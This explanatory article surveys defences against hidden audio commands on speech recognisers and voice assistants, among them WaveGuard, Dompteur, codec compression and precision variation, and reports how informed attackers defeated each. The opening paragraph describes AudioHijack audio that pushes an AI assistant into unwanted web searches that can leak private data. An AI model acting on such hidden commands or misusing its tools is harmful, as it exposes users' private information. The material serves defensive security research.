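In one of GPT-Live's two set-ups, built-in tools such as web search run without approval once the developer has enabled them. The wording of a search can reveal private information, and AudioHijack triggered unwanted searches more reliably than any other tool misuse. Developers can turn tools off for tasks that don't need them, such as summarising a recording. An attacker could then still make the assistant give a false summary, but couldn't make it send the user's calendar to a stranger.

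## Defences: making the machine hear what people hear

Limiting an assistant's tools reduces the harm a hidden command can do once it gets through. Other defences try to stop the recogniser from accepting the command, or to force the attacker to make it audible. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues tested two such defences on commands they had built themselves.

### A filter and a classifier

The filter deletes randomly chosen samples before the recogniser processes the audio. Distorted commands are already close to the limit of what a recogniser can transcribe, so slight damage should affect them more than ordinary speech. When the filter deleted 8 percent of the samples, Google's recogniser transcribed 26.6 percent of the distorted recordings correctly, down from 41.7 percent. Accuracy on ordinary speech fell by about one percentage point. Deleting 20 percent of the samples reduced accuracy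 on distorted recordings to 7.5 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary speech by about 14 points, a loss few users would accept.

Attackers can't know which samples the filter will delete, but they can run each candidate through their own copy of the filter many times and keep the ones that usually survive.

The classifier uses measurements of a sound to judge whether a person or a machine produced it. It caught 99.8 percent of the distorted commands and wrongly rejected 0.2 percent of ordinary ones, but it had been trained on other commands made in the same way. On 51 white-box commands, the noises built to match Sphinx's phoneme states, it caught only 69.3 percent. It also wrongly rejected 0.8 percent of recordings of English in various accents, four times the rate for ordinary commands.

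Carlini and colleagues warned that an attacker might design commands to get past both defences. In *HVAC*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) described hidden commands that evade such classifiers.

### Comparing two transcripts

A detector can catch attacks without being trained on examples of them. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) transcribed each recording twice, once as it arrived and once after a harmless change to the audio, and flagged it as an attack if the two transcripts differed too much. Such a change usually has little effect on the transcript of ordinary speech, but it often disrupts a finely tuned attack. In one example, the recogniser transcribed an altered recording of "this is no place for you" as "hey google", but produced the correct words after four of the five changes the team tried.

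Three of the changes are simple: lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, rounding the samples, and weakening very low and high frequencies. The other two reduce the recording to a compact description and rebuild the sound from it. One uses the energy in each mel band. The other, linear predictive coding, treats speech as a plain source sound shaped by the throat and mouth, and keeps only the shaping.

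All five changes detected Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech almost perfectly. They also caught at least 95 percent of the recordings made with Qin and colleagues' two methods, including the one designed to survive playback in a room. Detection was worse, at 83 to 92 percent, for an attack that only spoils the transcript.

Hussain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. Such an attacker needs a change δ that produces the command *t* both before and after the defender's change *g*:

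minimise loss(*x* + δ, *t*) + loss(*g*(*x* + δ), *t*), while the peak of δ stays below a limit

| Defender's change | Correct, uninformed attacker | Correct, informed attacker | Peak of informed attacker's change, relative to recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 50% | −33 dB |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 50% | −37 dB |
| Weakening low and high frequencies | 99.5% | 50% | −44 dB |
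| Rebuilding from mel bands | 100% | 95.5% | −29 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86% | −29 dB |

Half the recordings in each test were attacks, so a score of 50 percent is no better than guessing. The three simple changes therefore gave no protection. The two that rebuild the sound worked much better, because the attacker's alteration has to survive in a description that keeps little except speech.

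The informed attacker could still defeat WaveGuard's two better versions, but only by making the attack much easier to hear. Both detectors fell to 50 percent when the peak of the attacker's change reached about a sixth of the recording's height. Without any defence, the attacker needed a peak of less than a hundredth of that height.

### Why the attacker in the test has to adapt

A defence that works only against attackers who don't know about it fails once they read the paper describing it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly show most papers proposing defences to be wrong.

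Testing a defence against an informed attacker isn't enough if that attacker is weak. An earlier audio detector transcribed the first part of a recording alone and compared the result with the start of the full transcript. Its developers had tried several adaptive attacks on it, but Hussain and colleagues report that a later attack fooled it every time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) covers thirteen published defences, including this detector, that failed even though their developers had tested them against adaptive attacks.

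A study of compression as a defence shows how a weak test can mislead. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) passed recordings through neural audio codecs, which are compression programs trained on examples. The codec describes each short stretch of sound by the closest entry in a list of patterns. It then uses a second list to describe what the first left out, and so on. The fewer lists the codec uses, the more detail it discards.

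The attacks in this study only cause errors in transcripts. The defence appeared to work well against an attacker who ignored the codec. Small changes to the recordings raised the word error rate of a small version of Whisper from 5 to 38 percent, and the three codecs reduced it to between 9 and 11 percent. MP3 and Opus, two conventional formats, reduced it only to about 19 percent. A medium number of lists often worked best, since too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the attack.

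An informed attacker has to calculate a gradient through the codec. This is difficult because a tiny change to the sound usually leaves the closest entry the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to change the sound. A common workaround is to treat the codec as leaving the sound unchanged, but only when calculating the gradient. When the attacker used this method, the error rate stayed at about 7 percent, even with changes allowed to be five times as large as before.

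Prescott and colleagues then used a better approximation, which blends nearby entries according to their distance from the sound. This attack did far more damage, especially when the codec used few or a medium number of lists, and largely removed the medium setting's advantage. The 7 percent had been mostly the result of a weak attack, and the team says even its better attack may not be the worst case.

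### Dompteur's two filters

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, gave up on preventing every attack. Their reasoning is that someone who controls the sound can always replace it with a plain spoken command, and a recogniser that rejected that would also reject its owner. They aimed instead to force the attacker to make changes that people can hear. (*Dompteur* is French for "tamer".)

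Several members of the team had worked on the 2018 attack that hid commands under the MP3 hearing thresholds. Dompteur's first filter uses the same kind of threshold to delete the attacker's hiding places. The software divides a recording by time and frequency and compares the strength *S* of each part with the hearing threshold *H* there. It deletes the part if

*S* ≤ *H* + Φ

where Φ is a safety margin in decibels. Suppose the threshold at some frequency and moment is 30 decibels. A sound of 35 decibels survives when Φ is 0, but the filter deletes it when Φ is 12, even though people could just about hear it.

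The second filter removes frequencies below 200 and above 7,000 hertz, which contribute little to speech.

The team then trained a new version of Kaldi on filtered speech. On filtered speech, ordinary Kaldi's word error rate rose from 5.9 to 8.7 percent, while the retrained version with no safety margin had a rate of 6.1 percent. Eisenhofer and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary Kaldi relies on sounds people can't hear. That's plausible, but the filter also leaves gaps in the sound that ordinary Kaldi had never encountered in training, and these gaps alone could cause errors.

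The frequency filter alone slightly improved accuracy, with an error rate of 5.55 percent. That figure comes from the best of three training runs, tested on 333 sentences, so the improvement could be due to chance. The hearing filter does reduce accuracy, and larger margins reduce it more.

### An attacker who knows about Dompteur

The 2018 attack with masking failed completely against Dompteur because the filter deleted the parts of the sound that the attack relied on. The researchers therefore designed an attack that used full knowledge of the system and calculated gradients through both filters. They tried to make the system transcribe 50 speech recordings, each about five seconds long, as the same four-word sentence. They ran the search with four step sizes and kept the quietest successful attack for each recording.

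| System | Word error rate, ordinary speech | Attacks that worked | Average noise, relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack with masking | 5.90% | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB weaker |
| Dompteur, no margin | 6.10% | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB weaker |
| Dompteur, 6 dB margin | 6.45% | 46 of 50 | 4.7 dB stronger |
| Dompteur, 9 dB margin | 6.68% | 27 of 50 | 7.1 dB stronger |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | 7.37% | 2 of 50 | 15.6 dB stronger |
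| Dompteur, 14 dB margin | 7.83% | 0 of 50 | – |

The paper's headline figure is that Dompteur raises the noise in an attack by an average of 24.33 decibels. That is the difference between the first row and the 12-decibel row, and the 12-decibel average comes from only two successful attacks. The 6-decibel row is better evidence. The attack still worked on 46 recordings, but the noise had about three times the energy of the speech, and Dompteur made only about half a percentage point more errors on ordinary speech than standard Kaldi did.

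Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend a margin of at least 12 decibels against an attacker this strong. They don't treat the zero in the last row as proof of safety, because an attack might still succeed with other recordings or better methods.

Narrowing the frequency filter couldn't replace the hearing filter. When the team used only the frequency filter, the informed attacker moved the changes into the remaining frequencies, and the amount of noise hardly changed.

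Music was harder to protect than speech. With no margin, all 50 attacks on music worked, and the noise was 26 decibels weaker than the music. With a 12-decibel margin, only three worked, but their noise was still about 2 decibels weaker than the music. The researchers say that loudness varies more in music, which affects this measure, and that the recordings sounded about as distorted as the others.

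### What people heard

In the listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of six versions of each recording from 0 to 100. The versions were the original, an attack on ordinary Kaldi, attacks on Dompteur with margins of 0, 6 and 12 decibels, and a deliberately noisier version. The test used two recordings each of speech, music and birdsong. The team used a control question to exclude people who couldn't tell the noisiest version from the original.

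A statistical model based on which version of a recording a listener heard and a few facts about the listener explained 82 percent of the variation in ratings for speech, 76 percent for music and 69 percent for birdsong. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that listeners can clearly hear attacks on Dompteur. The percentages slightly overstate the evidence for this, since they include ratings of the original and the noisiest version, which people would rate differently regardless of Dompteur's effect. But the team chose recordings whose attacks at the 12-decibel margin were the least noisy, so typical attacks at that setting should be easier to hear.

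Listeners in this test could compare the versions and were asked to judge their quality, whereas someone who hears static in a song playing in the kitchen might blame the loudspeaker. The team hopes future systems will force attackers to change a recording so much that people hear the command itself, but Dompteur doesn't achieve that yet.

Making an attack audible also doesn't help an assistant that processes uploaded files with nobody listening.

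The researchers tested audio files on a hybrid recogniser that predates the current generation. They expect attacks played through a loudspeaker to need even more noise, so a smaller margin might be enough against those attacks, but they didn't test this.

### The same idea on newer recognisers

Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, tested a less demanding defence on several recognisers, including Whisper. It varies how precisely the computer rounds the numbers in the network. This had almost no effect on Whisper's ordinary accuracy, but it disrupted attacks. In one test, audio altered to fool Whisper at one precision always produced the target sentence at that precision, but did so only 28 and 39 percent of the time at the other two. If the recogniser chose its precision at random each time, about 56 percent of these attacks still worked.

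The same trick can also detect attacks by comparing the transcripts produced at different precisions, much as WaveGuard compares transcripts before and after a change. An attacker who knew about the detector defeated it by tuning the sound to all three precisions at once. Pizarro and colleagues then combined the detector with measurements of how uncertain the recogniser was about each part of its output. To get past one such combination, the attacker had to add noise roughly as strong as the speech, whereas noise 17 to 19 decibels below the speech had been enough to get past the precision check alone.

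At that point the combined detector was no better than guessing, so the protection depended entirely on somebody hearing the noise. The team says people would hear it easily but didn't run a listening test. This part of the study also covered only German speech and recognisers built on wav2vec 2.0, so it doesn't show how much noise an attacker would need against Whisper.

Another approach is to train the recogniser on attacks. Nafez and colleagues did this and made changes to audio designed to spoil transcripts much less effective. They also considered an attacker who knows their method and uses it to train a copy of the private recogniser. Two of the method's three parts gave only limited protection against this attacker. The third helped substantially but weakened the defence against attackers who used the original public model.

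### Which sounds these defences cover

Each defence mainly covers the kind of sound its developers had in mind. The 2016 filter and classifier target commands that people hear as noise. WaveGuard, Dompteur, the codecs and the precision check target changes hidden in other recordings. The codec results cover only attacks that spoil a transcript. None of these papers reports a test with ultrasound or nonsense words, so the defences' effect on those has to be inferred.

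Ultrasonic commands should get past most of these defences, because the microphone has already turned them into a voice. Dompteur would keep that voice, which is loud enough to hear in the recording. WaveGuard would probably get the same transcript before and after altering the audio. Stopping these commands takes microphone covers, jamming signals and distortion detectors designed for ultrasound.

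Dompteur also does little about distorted commands, because making an attack louder doesn't help when people can already hear it but don't understand it. WaveGuard might catch some, since the 2016 filter showed that slight damage can change their transcripts. But one of WaveGuard's two best changes, rebuilding the sound from mel bands, closely resembles the way attackers make distorted commands, so a command that has survived that process once may well survive it again.

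Nonsense words consist of ordinary speech sounds, which Dompteur is designed to preserve. Comparing transcripts could help when the recogniser's output is inconsistent, as when Google Assistant transcribed "voo terg spron" three ways. But an attacker would choose nonsense with a more stable transcript.

### Signals, confirmations and voice checks

A check on the command itself can work for all four kinds of sound. In the simplest check, the device beeps, vibrates or flashes whenever it accepts a command. An attacker could try to cancel the beep by playing the opposite wave, but Carlini and colleagues found this nearly impossible even in a mathematical model that made the attacker's job much easier than in reality. A loud noise could cover the beep, though it might also startle the owner.

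The weaker point is people, who get used to signals and stop noticing them, as they do with computer security warnings. Signals also help only if the owner is nearby and the action is reversible. A beep lets the owner turn airplane mode back on, but it comes too late if the phone has already sent a private message. Signals take almost no effort to add, so they are still worth having alongside other defences.

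A device can ask the user to confirm a command aloud before carrying it out. Since an attacker can hide a "yes" too, the device could instead ask the user to repeat random digits. The attacker would then need to hear the digits and answer in time. This is harder, but possible with a microphone near the device, like the one SurfingAttack hid under a table.

A question that machines can't understand would be better still. Some websites use audio CAPTCHAs, recordings of distorted letters or digits meant to be easy for people and hard for software. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues gave Google's recogniser 50 challenges from each of two services, and it perfectly transcribed more than half of one set and more than two thirds of the other. Recognisers have improved a lot since then, and people found the recordings difficult even at the time. Confirming on a screen doesn't depend on finding a question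 that only people can understand, though it gives up some of the convenience of a voice assistant.

The device can also check whether the voice belongs to its owner. This should stop a stranger's voice sent by ultrasound, and probably most noise and nonsense too, but only if the device checks the command as well as the wake phrase. This check helps less against an attacker who has a recording of the owner, since altered recordings can keep enough of the voice to pass.

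Voice cloning has made such recordings more valuable. In 2016 Carlini and colleagues cited a system that could imitate President George W. Bush from ten minutes of speech. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that clones trained on very small samples easily get past commercial voice checks. Detectors for synthetic speech often fail on cloning methods missing from their training data. Hong and colleagues recommend checking other evidence of identity as well as the voice.

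Voice checks also inconvenience the people they protect. The owner has to record samples first, everyone else in the household may need to do the same, and the device will sometimes reject the right person. Carlini and colleagues point out that this gives owners a reason to turn the check off.
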